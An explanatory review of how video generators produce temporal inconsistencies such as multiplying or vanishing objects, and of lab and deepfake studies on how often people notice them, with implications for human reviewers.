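# How well people notice temporal inconsistencies in AI-generated video, and what that means for human review

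## What temporal inconsistencies are and how noticing them is measured

A temporal inconsistency is an error in a video that a viewer can find only by comparing one moment with another. *Training Object Permanence in World Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from Google's Gemini Omni Flash 1.1, which was given the first half of an animated scene and a written prompt and generated the rest. Three coloured balls roll side by side into a tunnel and four come out, no longer in their lanes. Each frame looks plausible on its own, so a viewer has to compare the frames before the tunnel with those after it to see the error.

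Film-makers call one kind of temporal inconsistency a continuity error, a mismatch between shots or moments that should agree, such as a glass that is full in one shot and half empty in the next. In generated video, an AI model makes the whole picture, either from a written prompt alone (text-to-video) or from a prompt plus a starting image (image-to-video). The model isn't recording real objects, so three balls that roll into a tunnel may not come out as three. In a face swap, AI replaces only one person's face in real footage, and the hands and furniture behave normally because a camera recorded them.

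A newsroom or platform that asks people to vet video relies partly on them to notice errors like the fourth ball. How often they do depends on the kind of error, the task, and the scoring method.

### Kinds of temporal inconsistency

Researchers divide the subject in different ways. *Artifact-Bench* (Tang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) lists 30 types of error in generated video. *From Priors to Perception* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses eight categories of event that either break physical law or defy expectation. Most of the errors that take more than one frame to see fall into six kinds.

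The mildest temporal inconsistency is flicker or texture drift, in which a wall shimmers or a coat slowly changes shade with nothing in the scene to account for it. *MTOR* (2026), a paper on detection software, found that neighbouring frames resemble each other more closely, and more evenly, in generated clips than in real ones. This is a tendency across many clips, so an individual generated clip can still flicker, but a reviewer who relies on flicker will miss many that are very steady.

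An object's identity can change, as when a dog becomes a sheep (an example from Zhao and colleagues) or a face drifts into somebody else's over a long clip. The number of objects can also change. Zhang and colleagues gave Gemini Omni Flash a pool scene with a cue ball and a rack of six, and its continuation opened with at least twelve balls. *ArtiFix* (2026), which includes a checklist for an automated inspector, also describes cases where two objects fuse or one splits in two. Objects can also vanish or appear without cause. In the same pool clip, the purple ball at the front of the rack disappears when the cue ball hits it.

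Impossible motion includes people who jump instantly from one spot to another and balls that pass through a hole half their width. In the last category, events happen in the wrong order, such as a vase shattering before it falls. Zhao and colleagues made many of their examples deliberately, by shuffling frames, editing objects out or steering a generator. The clips therefore illustrate the categories but can't be used to estimate how often a generator makes each error on its own.

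An extra finger or a garbled shop sign differs from a temporal inconsistency because a viewer can see it in a single paused frame. Tang and colleagues make roughly this distinction, separating surface defects and malformed structures from violations that a viewer can recognise only by combining several frames with some common sense. The distinction is less clear in practice, and they let one clip carry labels of every sort. In a Seedance 2.5 clip from Zhang and colleagues, a ball loses its support but hangs in the air for several frames before it slowly starts to drop. Any one of those frames looks like a normal image of a falling ball. Yoo, Jung and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *PhysTrace* that earlier events limit what can happen later, so a frame that looks fine alone can contradict the ones before it.

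### How video models make frames, and where they lose things

Most current video models work on a compressed version of many frames together, rather than drawing the frames one by one. *GRACE* (2026) describes the usual arrangement of two networks. The first, an autoencoder, compresses video into a small grid of numbers and can expand the grid back into video. It commonly shrinks height and width eightfold and time fourfold, so 121 frames become 31 time slices. The second, a diffusion transformer, starts with a grid of random noise and removes the noise step by step, guided by the prompt. The autoencoder then expands the clean grid into frames.

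This basic procedure keeps no list of the objects in the video. While a ball is inside a tunnel, the slices from that time show only the tunnel, so the right number of balls emerges only if the network links the later slices to those from before the ball went in.

According to *RECAP-Forcing* (2026), most models denoise a fixed-length clip in one go, while newer ones extend a video block by block from what came earlier. The second method allows long videos, but the computation needed to relate every part of a video to every other part grows with the square of its length, so a practical model uses only the most recent blocks. *The Past Frames the Future* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, writes this window as blocks n − W to n − 1, where n is the block being generated and W is the number of earlier blocks the model can handle. If W is 4, block 10 depends on blocks 6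 to 9, and a woman who left the picture in block 3 has no further influence unless the designers have added a separate store for her. When she is supposed to return, the model may leave her out, duplicate her, change her features or substitute a lookalike. Similarly, if a character opens a door and the blocks that show this fall outside the window, the door may be shut the next time it appears.

Small errors also build up, because each block starts from the previous block's output, including its mistakes. *Goodbye Drift* (2026) notes that no later frame exists to correct the sequence. If the system restarts from the last few frames to escape the drift, an object can come back in a different pose or colour, or as a different object. Storing more history is of limited help because attention, the operation a transformer uses to select what to draw on, favours nearby material. *OmniMem* (2026)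 reports that older blocks therefore tend to go unselected even when they are available.

### Tests with hidden objects

Several groups measured these failures in 2026 by hiding something in a video and checking how it looked when it reappeared. *Out of Sight, Out of Mind?* (Ma, Liufu and Gkioxari, 2026) has 225 tasks, each with a starting picture and a prompt that sets a process going, such as water pouring into a glass or an air mattress deflating through an open valve. Partway through, a piece of cardboard blocks the view, the lights go out, or the camera turns away. A clip succeeds if the process has progressed by the time it is visible again, the physics is right, and everything else is unchanged. No model's success rate reached 10%. Google's Veo 3 scored 8.7%, OpenAI's Sora 2 Pro scored 8.1%, and all four models that take camera instructions scored zero.

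In a further experiment with Veo 3 and Sora 2 Pro, the process continued in 84.6% of clips when it stayed visible and in 17.4% when something hid it. The share of complete successes fell from 46.2% to 12.4%. For example, these models can show a mattress deflating, but the mattress stops deflating when the light goes off. In another Veo 3 clip, a rectangular sponge is round when it reappears. An AI model judged the clips, and it agreed with three human annotators about as well as they agreed with one another.

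*MemoBench* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) had ten models turn the camera away from a moving or changing object and then back, with 360 reference clips as a guide. Its main score is the share of frames after the return in which object-finding software locates the object, weighted by the software's confidence. The best model, HunyuanWorldPlay, scored 0.582 out of 1 and the worst 0.157. LTX-Video scored 0.330, partly because it barely moved the camera, so the object never left the frame. It also ranked first on three of the four measures of general video quality. Automatic consistency scores inherently favor nearly still videos, because such videos are very consistent.

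Zhang and colleagues compared newer systems, but their results rank the models without showing how often each one fails. Twenty raters made a total of 361 choices between paired anonymous clips. Wan 3.0 Prime and MiniMax H3 tied for first, each winning 77.9% of its comparisons, but both still showed a ball passing through a hole half its width. Third place went to a much lower-resolution model that the team had trained on 1.5 million synthetic clips of hidden and colliding objects.

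The scenes in that last test mostly last five seconds, so a short window is unlikely to be the whole reason why balls multiply. Chen, Guo and colleagues also warn in their survey that poor modelling of motion or faulty rendering produces the same symptoms. *Tracking Is Not Permanence* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) examines V-JEPA 2, a model that predicts abstract features of missing video and doesn't draw pictures. Just after a moving ball went out of sight, the model's prediction was nearer to "still there" than to "gone" in 92% of scenes. About a quarter of a second later, the figure was zero. Yet the part of the network that takes in the video still held the relevant information, because a simple readout recovered what was in a closed box for the 3.5 seconds that followed. The predicting part wasn't using it. Brief extra training on synthetic boxes raised correct predictions about a boxed ball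 from 5% to 100%. The scenes are artificial, and V-JEPA 2 is related to the picture generators but isn't one. Together with the result from Zhang and colleagues, though, this suggests that the failure comes partly from training and that more training can reduce it, so reviewers may not be able to rely on miscounted balls for long.

All these tests evaluate the generator, not whether a person would notice its errors. The judges knew what was supposed to happen. Someone who sees the mattress clip without that knowledge has no reason to think the mattress should be flat by then, and only a viewer who counted the first three balls would notice that the fourth is an error.

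### Three tasks that studies often run together

Unprompted noticing means spotting an error while watching a clip for its own sake. This is less automatic than it sounds, because people can fail to notice a large visible change between one view and the next, which is called change blindness. Unprompted noticing is also hard to study, because asking "did you see the fourth ball?" tells the viewer where to look.

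In the usual laboratory task, viewers are asked to judge whether a clip is real or generated. They know that some of the clips are generated, and they can be right for reasons unrelated to time, such as waxy skin, an unlikely subject or luck. Li, Zhen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Skyra* that one error is enough to call a clip fake, while calling it real means ruling out every error. A score on this task measures overall detection, not how many viewers saw a temporal inconsistency.

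Marking where and when an error occurs is much more demanding. Li and colleagues had professional annotators record each error's type, a written explanation, a time span and a box on the picture, with a matching real video for comparison. Even so, the annotators struggled to find precise cues in some high-quality clips, and their labels on low-quality ones were often noisy. Yoo and colleagues marked the interval of the impossible event in 499 videos. Each was paired with a possible version, so they could look for the point where the two diverged, a comparison that a reviewer with an unknown clip can't make. They still dropped eight of 16 categories from their timing test because clutter, hidden objects or ambiguous identities made the moment hard to pinpoint.

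Success at one task doesn't guarantee success at another. A viewer may call the tunnel clip generated because the balls look too glossy, without counting them. Another may see the fourth ball but take it for a magic trick.

### Hit rates, false alarms and d-prime

In the real-or-generated task, a reviewer's hit rate, H, is the share of generated clips they call generated, and their false-alarm rate, F, is the share of real clips they call generated. Both rates are needed, because a reviewer who calls every clip generated has a hit rate of 100%.

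Balanced accuracy combines the two. It is the average of the hit rate and the share of real clips called real:

balanced accuracy = (H + (1 − F)) / 2

Guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 50% whatever the mix of clips, which is not true of plain accuracy. Ma and colleagues collected labels from three annotators, who judged, among other things, whether 180 generated clips stayed coherent across the hidden stretch, a judgement specifically about temporal inconsistency. On average, two annotators gave the same answer for 91% of clips, but the figure drops to 63% when one annotator's answers are treated as the truth and the other's are scored by balanced accuracy. A gap that wide arises when one answer is much more common than the other, so that agreement on the common answer hides disagreement about the rare one.

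The other standard measure is d-prime, which estimates how well a reviewer separates generated from real clips, whatever the reviewer's readiness to say "generated":

d-prime = z(H) − z(F)

The function z turns a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. A share of 50% gives 0, 84% gives about 1, and 10% gives about −1.28. A d-prime of zero means the viewer cannot tell the clips apart.

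Two hypothetical reviewers, A and B, each catch 50% of generated clips, but A wrongly flags 10% of real clips and B wrongly flags 50%. D-prime is the z-score of the hit rate minus the z-score of the false-alarm rate. It is 0 − (−1.28), or about 1.28, for A and 0 − 0 = 0 for B, which means B does no better than chance at telling generated clips from real ones.

| Reviewer | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Balanced accuracy | d-prime |
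|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 10% | 70% | 1.28 |
| B | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| C | 90% | 50% | 70% | 1.28 |
| D | 74% | 26% | 74% | 1.29 |

C catches nearly all the generated clips but also calls half the real ones fake. Even so, C tells the two apart exactly as well as A, who needs more evidence before calling a clip fake. D has nearly the same d-prime but a higher balanced accuracy, because D's threshold is midway between theirs. A difference of a few points in balanced accuracy between two groups of viewers can therefore reflect caution as much as the ability to tell real clips from generated ones.

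The formula assumes that viewers' impressions of real and of generated clips follow bell curves of equal width. It also gives no usable result when a rate is exactly 0% or 100%, because z is then infinite, so researchers adjust such rates slightly before calculating. Studies of unprompted noticing usually have no false-alarm rate. To get one, researchers have to show some viewers a clean version of the clip and count how many report an error that isn't there.

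## Laboratory studies of continuity errors in film

Psychologists began measuring how often people notice temporal inconsistencies long before AI-generated video existed. They planted changes in ordinary film and photographs, so they knew what each change was and when it occurred. Viewers didn't have to judge whether a clip was real, so the experiments measured how often they noticed the inconsistency itself, not how often they could identify a fake video. None of the experiments used AI-generated video, so applying their results to it requires some inference.

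Film-makers already suspected that audiences miss most continuity errors. *Change blindness* (Simons and Levin, 1997) gives examples from two films. In *Ace Ventura: When Nature Calls*, the pieces on a chessboard disappear between one shot and the next, and in *Goodfellas* a child's building blocks come and go. Crews shoot scenes out of order, so almost every cut contains some mistake of this kind. The film-maker Edward Dmytryk estimated, from experience rather than measurement, that viewers watching an actor's eyes will ignore a mismatched arm or hand nine times out of ten. Film-makers still have reason to fix glaring errors, because a single viewer who notices one can point it out to everyone else.

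### Swapping the actor

Viewers also miss much larger errors. Levin and Simons, in *Failure to detect changes to attended objects in motion pictures* (1997), made short films in which one actor replaces another at a cut. In one, an actor walks through an empty classroom and starts to sit down, the camera cuts to a closer view, and a different actor finishes sitting down. Of 40 viewers, 33% reported the switch. The two actors were easy to tell apart and nobody else was in the scene, so inattention to the person who changed is an unlikely explanation.

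Simons (2000), in *Current Approaches to Change Blindness*, describes an earlier film of his in which a box replaced the central object, a soda bottle on a table, while the camera briefly panned away. No viewer noticed the change.

People also miss such changes in person, so passive viewing and the abrupt shifts in viewpoint at film cuts may not fully explain these failures. In 1998 the same two psychologists tried the swap on a university campus. A man with a map asked a pedestrian for directions, and two people carrying a door walked between them. Behind the door, one of the carriers took the first man's place. The newcomer had different clothes, a different haircut and a clearly different voice, but Simons reports that only about half of the pedestrians noticed.

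In the first run, seven of 15 people noticed the swap, and all seven were students of about the experimenters' age. When the experimenters repeated it dressed as construction workers, only four of 12 students reported it unprompted. One who missed it said she had just seen a construction worker. With so few people, the drop could partly be luck, but it fits the idea that viewers retain the category of what they saw but not the features that distinguish one member from another.

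### Why a cut hides a change

When something changes in plain view, the picture jumps or flickers at that spot, and this motion signal draws attention there. A cut changes the whole picture at once, so motion signals across the frame mask the one from the change. A blink or rapid eye movement has much the same effect. To notice the change, the viewer then has to remember the earlier view well enough to compare it with the later one, and usually has no reason to do so.

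Experiments with still photographs support this account. Simons and Levin review some in which an original and an altered photograph alternate with a short blank screen between them. Viewers almost never find the change in the first cycle, and they still haven't found some changes after nearly a minute. Without the blank screen, they find the changes easily. In another experiment, people studied photographs for a memory test, and a computer altered the pictures during their eye movements. They missed nearly 70% of the changes, and half of the participants failed to notice when two people in a photograph exchanged heads.

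In another experiment, which more closely resembles a busy video, small patterns of dots flashed onto the picture at the moment it changed. The dots didn't cover the change, but people still needed time and effort to find it. So people can miss a fully visible change if something else on the screen flashes at the same moment.

Viewers can miss a change and still remember the earlier view. *The relationship between change detection and recognition of centrally attended objects* reports three experiments with changes to central objects in films. Viewers who missed the change still did better than chance on a recognition test in almost all conditions. Simons and Ambinder, in *Change Blindness* (2005), argue from similar results that people sometimes store enough about both views to detect a change but never compare them. If so, a specific question ("was she wearing that scarf earlier?") might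 help a reviewer more than a general one, though these experiments didn't test that.

### Noticing by chance and searching on purpose

Simons distinguishes between two kinds of experiment. In an incidental task, such as the actor swap, viewers don't know that anything will change. In an intentional task, such as the alternating photographs, they are looking for a change. The people studying for the memory test fell between the two, because they knew that pictures might change but had something else to do. A moderator who checks clips mainly for violence and secondarily for signs of AI generation is probably in a similar position.

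In *Change blindness blindness*, Beck, Levin and Angelone (2007) used the same photographs to compare students who knew that changes would occur with 102 students who did not. Each photograph showed a room or a table with four to 11 objects. It disappeared for a fifth of a second, and when it returned, one object had been replaced by another, such as a clock by a picture. The 102 students thought they were searching for a pair of eyeglasses. There were none, so they had to look through the whole scene before it changed.

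Of the students who were searching for changes, 91% identified them on most of their trials. Only 38% of the eyeglass group identified theirs. The two figures aren't quite the same measure, because a student can be surprised only once and the eyeglass group therefore had a single trial each. The results for each level of clutter are a fairer comparison:

| Objects in the scene | Searching for a change | Not expecting one |
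|---|---|---|
| 4 | 96% | 65% |
| 7 | 80% | 41% |
| 10 | 50% | 9% |

Searching helped at every level, but even people who knew that something would change missed it half the time in a scene with ten objects. They also had an advantage over a reviewer, because every trial contained a change.

Expectations affect where people look. In earlier work that Beck and colleagues describe, viewers were better at noticing a lamp switching on than a lamp changing from blue to green. Lamps often switch on but rarely change colour, and viewers seem to watch the features that normally vary. Knowledge of the subject also helps. Simons and Ambinder cite a study in which experts in American football were better than complete novices at finding meaningful changes in football scenes.

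### Events in the wrong order, and missing moments

A video can also show actions in the wrong order. In *Default processing of event sequences*, Hymel, Levin and Baker (2016) showed people videos of events, some of which contained an out-of-order action. Viewers couldn't consistently detect these errors. They performed very poorly when they had to do a second task at the same time, and in a version where they weren't told to expect an error, they almost never noticed one.

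Viewers performed better when the video ended immediately after the misordered action. Checking the order of events seems to take effort, and viewers have little chance to do it when the next action follows at once. Hymel (2013) interprets the result this way in a doctoral thesis, *The Detection of Unexpected Events and Implications for Event Perception*, and adds that the failures don't appear to come from trouble understanding the videos. A reviewer who pauses after each action might therefore catch more errors than one who lets the clip run, but this is an extrapolation, because the viewers didn't choose when the video stopped.

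Viewers may register a reversal without being able to report it. Ding (2022), in *The Influence of Sequence Reversal on Event Perception*, looked for evidence of this by testing viewers' memory and asking them to mark where one event ended and another began. When an action was out of order, viewers didn't take in more visual detail or mark more boundaries. Reversals made it harder to remember where the current event belonged in the sequence, but this effect disappeared when viewers were also marking boundaries. Ding concludes that reversals have some influence on lower-level processing, but that viewers are rarely aware of them.

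Daniel Levin, whose laboratory produced much of this work, describes one example in an interview in Neuroscience News' *How the Brain Affects the Way We Perceive Movies*. His group showed people films in which someone uses a screwdriver before picking it up. Viewers found the reversal extremely hard to detect, even though they could see each shot clearly.

The interview is mainly about a smaller kind of error. When an editor cuts in the middle of an action, the second shot can pick up exactly where the first stopped, repeat a few frames, or skip a few. Editors disagree about which looks best. Levin's group made films with different amounts of repetition and skipping, showed each person a film once, and asked how smooth it looked. Viewers rated everything from a 400-millisecond repeat to a 400-millisecond skip as equally smooth. Levin thought this was a mistake, so the group ran the experiment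 twice more, adding questions about gaps, overlaps and speed in the last version, and still found no difference.

Viewers rated a skip of a full second as less smooth than an exact match. They could also tell smaller mismatches from exact matches when they watched a film repeatedly or compared versions of it. In *Perceiving versus scrutinizing*, Levin says he believes this explains the strong preferences found in earlier studies, where people could try one version after another. A single viewing at normal speed is therefore a poor test for a jump of a third of a second, which the same reviewer may see on replay.

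### Changes that are too slow to see

People can miss a slow change even when no interruption hides the motion signal, as Simons, Franconeri and Reimer (2000) showed in *Change blindness in the absence of a visual disruption*. Participants searched photographs in which an object faded in or out, or changed colour, over 12 seconds, then clicked on the place that had changed. Other participants saw the same changes with a quarter-second blank between the two versions, and a control group saw an instant swap with no blank.

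Two later studies used the same approach. *Change blindness to gradual changes in facial expressions* (David, Laloyaux and colleagues, 2006) used staged photographs of three actors in which one actor's face slowly morphed from a neutral to an emotional expression. *A novel, semi-automatic procedure for generating slow change blindness stimuli* (Frey, Koenig and colleagues, 2024) used cartoon scenes in which a large object near the centre, such as a car, gradually changed colour over 16 seconds. The figures below are the share of changes that people identified.

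| Change | Quick, in full view | Across a short blank | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object appears or vanishes (Simons and colleagues) | 97% | 57% | 64% |
| Object changes colour (Simons and colleagues) | 92% | 41% | 31% |
| Facial expression changes (David and colleagues) | 84% | about three times the slow rate | 15% |
| Yellow becomes orange, three scenes (Frey and colleagues) | nearly 80% | not tested | 0% |

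In the first row, participants found slow changes at least as often as changes across a blank. Simons and colleagues suspected that this was because an object fading in or out is transparent halfway through, which never happens in a normal photograph. They tested this with colour changes, where every intermediate colour looks plausible, and the slow changes became harder to find than the ones across a blank. Some of the correct answers were also luck. Participants who saw only one picture of each pair, and had to guess what might change, got 20% of the colour changes right, so 31% is not far above guessing.

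Within the range that the experiment covered, from under 1% of the picture to about 12%, larger changes weren't reliably easier to find.

The three yellow-to-orange scenes were the hardest that Frey and colleagues tested. Across all their colour pairs, 12% of 923 viewers reported the slow change, and the most noticed pair, blue to yellow, reached about 25%. Viewers reported 44% of the one-second changes in the same videos, so most people were at least trying. Viewers also missed most slow changes in a further experiment without the quick changes, which could have distracted them or taught them to look for the wrong thing. In that experiment, 58 people watched three videos each and reported four of 174 slow changes. These viewers knew only that the picture might change. David and colleagues gave their participants a demonstration and told them to look for a gradual change, and 85% still missed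 the change of expression. Participants did better with faces than with colours in the same scenes.

Memory may also be less help in detecting slow changes than changes across cuts. In *Memory representations during slow change blindness* (Frey, Koenig and colleagues, 2024), viewers watched a 20-second video in which the colour of a large object drifted for 16 seconds. A mask then covered the object, and viewers had to say whether a new picture of it matched what they had just been looking at. The results suggest that people who miss the drift have a detailed but brief memory of the object's recent appearance, and a longer-lasting memory that is too coarse to separate the stages of the change. Comparing the two wouldn't reveal much, so prompting viewers to think back may be less useful for a drifting colour than for a swapped actor.

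A participant in one of the pilot studies by Simons and colleagues chose to study the picture at the start, close her eyes until the end, and then look for a difference. Reviewers can improve on this by putting the first and last frames of a clip side by side, so they don't have to remember the first one.

### Why people expect to notice

Most people overestimate how well they notice continuity errors. In a study from 2000 that Beck and colleagues summarise, participants predicted 83% success at noticing changes that only 11% of viewers had noticed in the original experiments. People were still overconfident when the question described a gap of more than an hour between the two shots. In a follow-up study from 2002, fewer than 15% of participants mentioned memory when explaining their answers, and some said that the changes would pop out.

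Beck's own experiment shows that people can judge how well they search but don't realise how much their success depends on searching. Students who imagined searching for changes predicted that they would notice 71% of them, close to the 78% that searchers achieved. Students who imagined an unexpected change predicted nearly the same, 68%, and 83% of them expected to notice most of the changes, but only 38% of people who faced an unexpected change noticed it. Telling these students that they would have been busy looking for eyeglasses barely lowered their predictions. When the same people made predictions for both tasks, the predictions differed by about 11 percentage points, much less than the real gap.

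Simons and Ambinder suggest that experiencing change blindness first-hand could make people more vigilant, which is reasonable, but they did not test it. Beck and colleagues describe another consequence. A witness in a waiting room who wrongly believes they would have seen a purse disappear may testify confidently that there was no purse. Similarly, a viewer who saw nothing odd in a clip may treat that as good evidence that the clip has no errors, when it is weak evidence unless they were looking for them.

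### Which findings apply to generated clips

A generated clip is often a single unbroken shot. If a cup vanishes from a table mid-shot, no cut hides the motion signal, so viewers should notice far more often than they noticed the actor swap. This is an inference from the quick changes in photographs, which were otherwise still. In a clip with a moving camera and a crowd, other movement competes for attention, as the flashed dots did. The purple ball in the pool clip described earlier disappears as the cue ball hits it, probably when a viewer has the most other movement to follow.

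Changes to an object that is out of sight are also no easier to notice when there is no cut. If balls multiply inside a tunnel, the viewer can't see the change happen, just as the pedestrian couldn't when the door passed. The closest laboratory case to a camera turning away from a table and back is the soda bottle experiment, in which nobody noticed the change. Generators are particularly bad at keeping track of hidden objects, so some of their most serious errors happen where people are least likely to see them.

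A slow drift in a coat or a face should be harder to notice than an error across a cut, and the gradual-change studies are fairly direct evidence for this. But their drifts lasted 12 to 16 seconds, while many generated clips last only five or ten, and the experiments provide little evidence about changes that take between one and 12 seconds. The results apply best to long videos, where a model's small errors have time to accumulate. Drift in generated video also occurs alongside changes in lighting and angle that would alter the colour of a real coat anyway. The laboratory scenes had no such changes, so if anything they may have made the task too easy. Viewers also may not be monitoring a coat's colour, since it doesn't normally vary.

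The studies of event order are harder to apply to AI-generated video. The screwdriver film shows normal actions in separate shots, and only their order is wrong. A generator could make the same mistake by showing someone drinking from a glass and then filling it, and viewers would probably miss that too. A vase that shatters before it falls, all in one shot, is also physically impossible. People may notice that much more easily, but none of these experiments settles whether they do.

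Reviewers have some advantages over the people in these studies, since they know that a clip may contain errors and can replay it, pause it and compare frames. The experiments suggest that all of this should help, so the rates for a single unwarned viewing are a better guide to ordinary audiences than to careful reviewers. But reviewers who get good at spotting continuity errors may wrongly flag real footage, because almost every cut in a professional film contains one. A jacket that moves from a man's shoulder to the back of his chair between shots is no sign that the film is AI-generated, but the same change within a single unbroken shot would be very suspicious. Reviewers therefore need to establish first whether they are looking at one shot or two.

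## What viewers notice with and without a warning

In lab experiments, people who knew that something in a photograph would change found far more changes than people who didn't. A warning that a video may be fake helps viewers less, because they still don't know what kind of error to look for, and the clip may not have one. The warning also makes them suspicious of real clips. An experiment on warnings therefore has to count both the extra fakes people catch and the extra real clips they reject.

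### One face swap among five clips

Lewis, Vu and colleagues (2023), in *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, recruited 1,093 adults in the UK, divided them at random into three groups, and then removed 13 who had already seen the deepfake used in the study. Everyone first watched a one-minute interview with the actor Tom Cruise, to get used to his face and voice, and then five more clips of him. One group saw only real clips. For the other two groups, the fourth clip was a face swap by the visual-effects artist Chris Ume.

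The group that saw only real clips and one of the groups that saw the swap got no warning. After the last clip, the researchers asked both groups whether they had noticed anything out of the ordinary. Among those who had seen only real clips, 34.1% said yes, compared with 32.9% of those who had seen the swap. The first figure is a false-alarm rate, so the second is not evidence that a third of viewers caught the fake. The experiment was large enough to rule out an increase of more than about five or six percentage points from the swap.

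The people who said yes then pointed to the clip that bothered them. In both groups they most often chose the second clip, which was real. Among people who had seen the swap, it was the next most common choice, so a few may have noticed something.

About 36% of participants had heard of deepfakes before the experiment. They were about 12 percentage points more likely than the others to report something odd, and younger people also reported more than older people. But neither group reported significantly more when a deepfake was present. Knowing about deepfakes seems to have made people more likely to call a clip strange, but no better at spotting the fake.

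The researchers explained to the third group what deepfakes are, warned them that at least one of the five clips was a deepfake, and asked them to pick out the fakes. Only 21.6% picked the face swap and nothing else.

The 21.6% figure counts only people who picked the swap and no other clip. Everyone else, about 78% of the group, accused at least one real clip. Because 45% of the group picked two or more clips, and some of them must have included the swap, the share who flagged it could be anywhere from 21.6% to about 67%. Among people who picked exactly one clip, 39% chose the swap, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. Warned viewers therefore had some ability to find the fake, though most still got it wrong.

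The scoring is also strict. Lewis and colleagues point out that someone who judges 65% of individual clips correctly would get five in a row right only about 12% of the time.

Confidence in their own ability, knowledge of deepfakes and skill with social media didn't predict participants' success. Older participants did slightly better, by about three points per decade. This may be because younger people flagged more clips, and flagging even one real clip made an answer wrong.

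The experiment used only one actor and one fake, from an earlier generation of the technology. It measured overall detection, and few of the temporal inconsistencies that affect generated video can occur in a face swap. The warned and unwarned groups also answered different questions. No warned group saw only real clips, so the results can't separate the warning's effect on people's ability to detect fakes from its effect on their suspicion.

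### Asking afterwards

A more specific question produced a different result. In *Is Seeing Believing?* (Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues, 2026), 365 US adults each watched one of four versions of a seven-and-a-half-minute talk about viruses. In two versions, the researchers had pasted an animated portrait over the speaker's face. They waited until the video ended to ask viewers whether it had been digitally altered.

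| Version | "Yes" | "No" | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched recording | 14% | 47% | 39% |
| Synthetic voice | 32% | 30% | 38% |
| Synthetic face | 42% | 27% | 31% |
| Synthetic face and voice | 54% | 18% | 28% |

If "I don't know" counts as not calling the video altered, d-prime is about 0.9 for the synthetic face and 1.2 for the face and voice together. Without a warning, viewers of the Tom Cruise clips showed no ability to tell fake from real. One likely reason for the difference is the lower quality of the synthetic face. That experiment dates from 2023, and its animated face was only 256 pixels square. The wording of the question also matters. "Digitally altered" prompts people to reinterpret something that had looked slightly off, while "out of the ordinary" could cover an odd remark or haircut.

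In another experiment in the same paper, Wegmann and colleagues delayed the sound by a second, so the speaker's lips and voice were out of sync throughout the talk. No paused frame contains this error, although it isn't a temporal inconsistency in the sense of one moment contradicting another. Of the people who saw the delayed version, 41% said that the video had been altered, compared with 10% for the untouched version. Many of the others probably noticed the lag and blamed a bad upload, which is usually the right explanation. A reviewer can likewise see an error in a generated clip and attribute it to compression or editing.

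### Unwarned viewing of fully generated video

As of late 2026, nobody seems to have repeated the Tom Cruise experiment with fully generated clips and published the results. Such a study would show a generated clip to one unwarned group and only real clips to another. The other evidence on unwarned viewing is much weaker.

Some of the evidence comes from comments people write without being asked about AI. *AI Awareness and Tobacco Policy Messaging Among US Adults* collected open comments from four groups given different information about where a video had come from. Three of the 125 people given no information about its origin mentioned AI, compared with 14 of the 116 people told it was AI. The researchers classed these remarks as comments on the voice, so they are little evidence of what people noticed in the picture. Open comments can also miss things people noticed but didn't bother to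 mention.

People also describe being fooled. *User Negotiations of Authenticity, Ownership, and Governance on AI-Generated Video Platforms* (2025) includes comments from users of OpenAI's video app Sora who had taken a clip for real and then realised it was AI. In *Adolescents' Experiences of Social Media Content Types and Wellbeing*, a 16-year-old tells an interviewer that "sometimes it takes you a minute to realise that that's not real", and that someone who wasn't paying attention could easily take it as fact and move on.

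These accounts all come from people who eventually found out. Viewers who never realise have nothing to report, so comments and interviews can't show how many such viewers there are. The accounts do suggest that people who scroll quickly often don't look for errors at all.

### Where people look when they search

Eye tracking shows more directly what changes when viewers are told to search. For *Perceived authenticity drives gaze behavior when watching AI-generated videos of physical scenes*, Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2026) recorded the eye movements of 40 people at the University of Cambridge, using 80 five-second clips, half of them real. Google's Veo 3.1, a generator from October 2025, made the other half from a description and one frame of each real clip. Half of the scenes were physics demonstrations, such as a lit match going into a glass of water, and the rest were professional stock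 footage of nature, wildlife, food and sport. None showed an identifiable person, so viewers couldn't rely on their familiarity with faces.

The participants first watched 20 clips as they would watch anything online and described each in a sentence. After a break, they watched 20 others, said whether each was AI-generated, and named any signs that it was. Nobody saw both the real and the generated version of a scene.

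When people were looking for fakes, their eyes paused on more places in the generated clips, stayed at each for less time, and made longer jumps between them than in ordinary viewing. Everyone did the ordinary viewing first, so practice or tiredness could explain part of the change. The reverse order would have been worse, because people who have just spent eight minutes looking for fakes can't easily go back to watching normally.

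In one generated clip, a burning stick bursts a balloon. At the same time, a temporal inconsistency appears on a rotating apparatus nearby, where one stick becomes two. People who were just watching looked mostly at the burst and then at the scraps on the table, while people who were searching spread their attention more widely and spent more of it on the apparatus.

In a second clip, an orange ball rolls quickly from left to right while a tennis ball gradually turns from green to brown. All the viewers compared were looking for signs that the clip was generated. Those who wrongly judged it real had looked more at other parts of the picture than those who judged it generated. A slow colour change was hard to see in the laboratory even when nothing else moved, and in this clip the rolling ball also draws the eye away from the tennis ball.

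Shi and colleagues plausibly conclude that people missed the error because they were looking elsewhere, but their evidence is gaze maps from clips they chose as illustrations. On average, only about ten people judged each clip, so the two groups in the tennis-ball comparison are very small. Viewers may also have looked at the ball longer because they had noticed it changing colour. Across all the clips, viewers who took a generated clip for real paused on more places than those who weren't fooled. This is consistent with searching and finding nothing, but it doesn't show that they missed a particular error.

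Looking at the right place may not be enough either. *Attention Capture Is Not Detection* (Deng, 2026) reports a study in which 59 people judged whether still photographs contained AI edits while their webcams estimated where they were looking. Their gaze landed on the edited area in about 81% of the trials with edited pictures, but they judged only about half of those pictures correctly. Larger edits drew more looking, but whether people recognised an edit depended mainly on whether it made sense in the scene. People missed plausible edits, such as a cat in place of a dog, more often than implausible ones, such as a toaster in the same spot. A tennis ball that turns brown during a video can likewise look plausible to a viewer who doesn't remember that it was green.

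### How accurate the searchers were

The searchers in the Cambridge study judged 66.4% of the clips correctly, and 36 of the 40 did better than chance. Accuracy was higher on the physics clips (70.8%) than on the professional footage (62.0%). A physics demonstration usually has one main event with a predictable outcome, which may make errors easier to find than in a shot of a leopard walking through snow.

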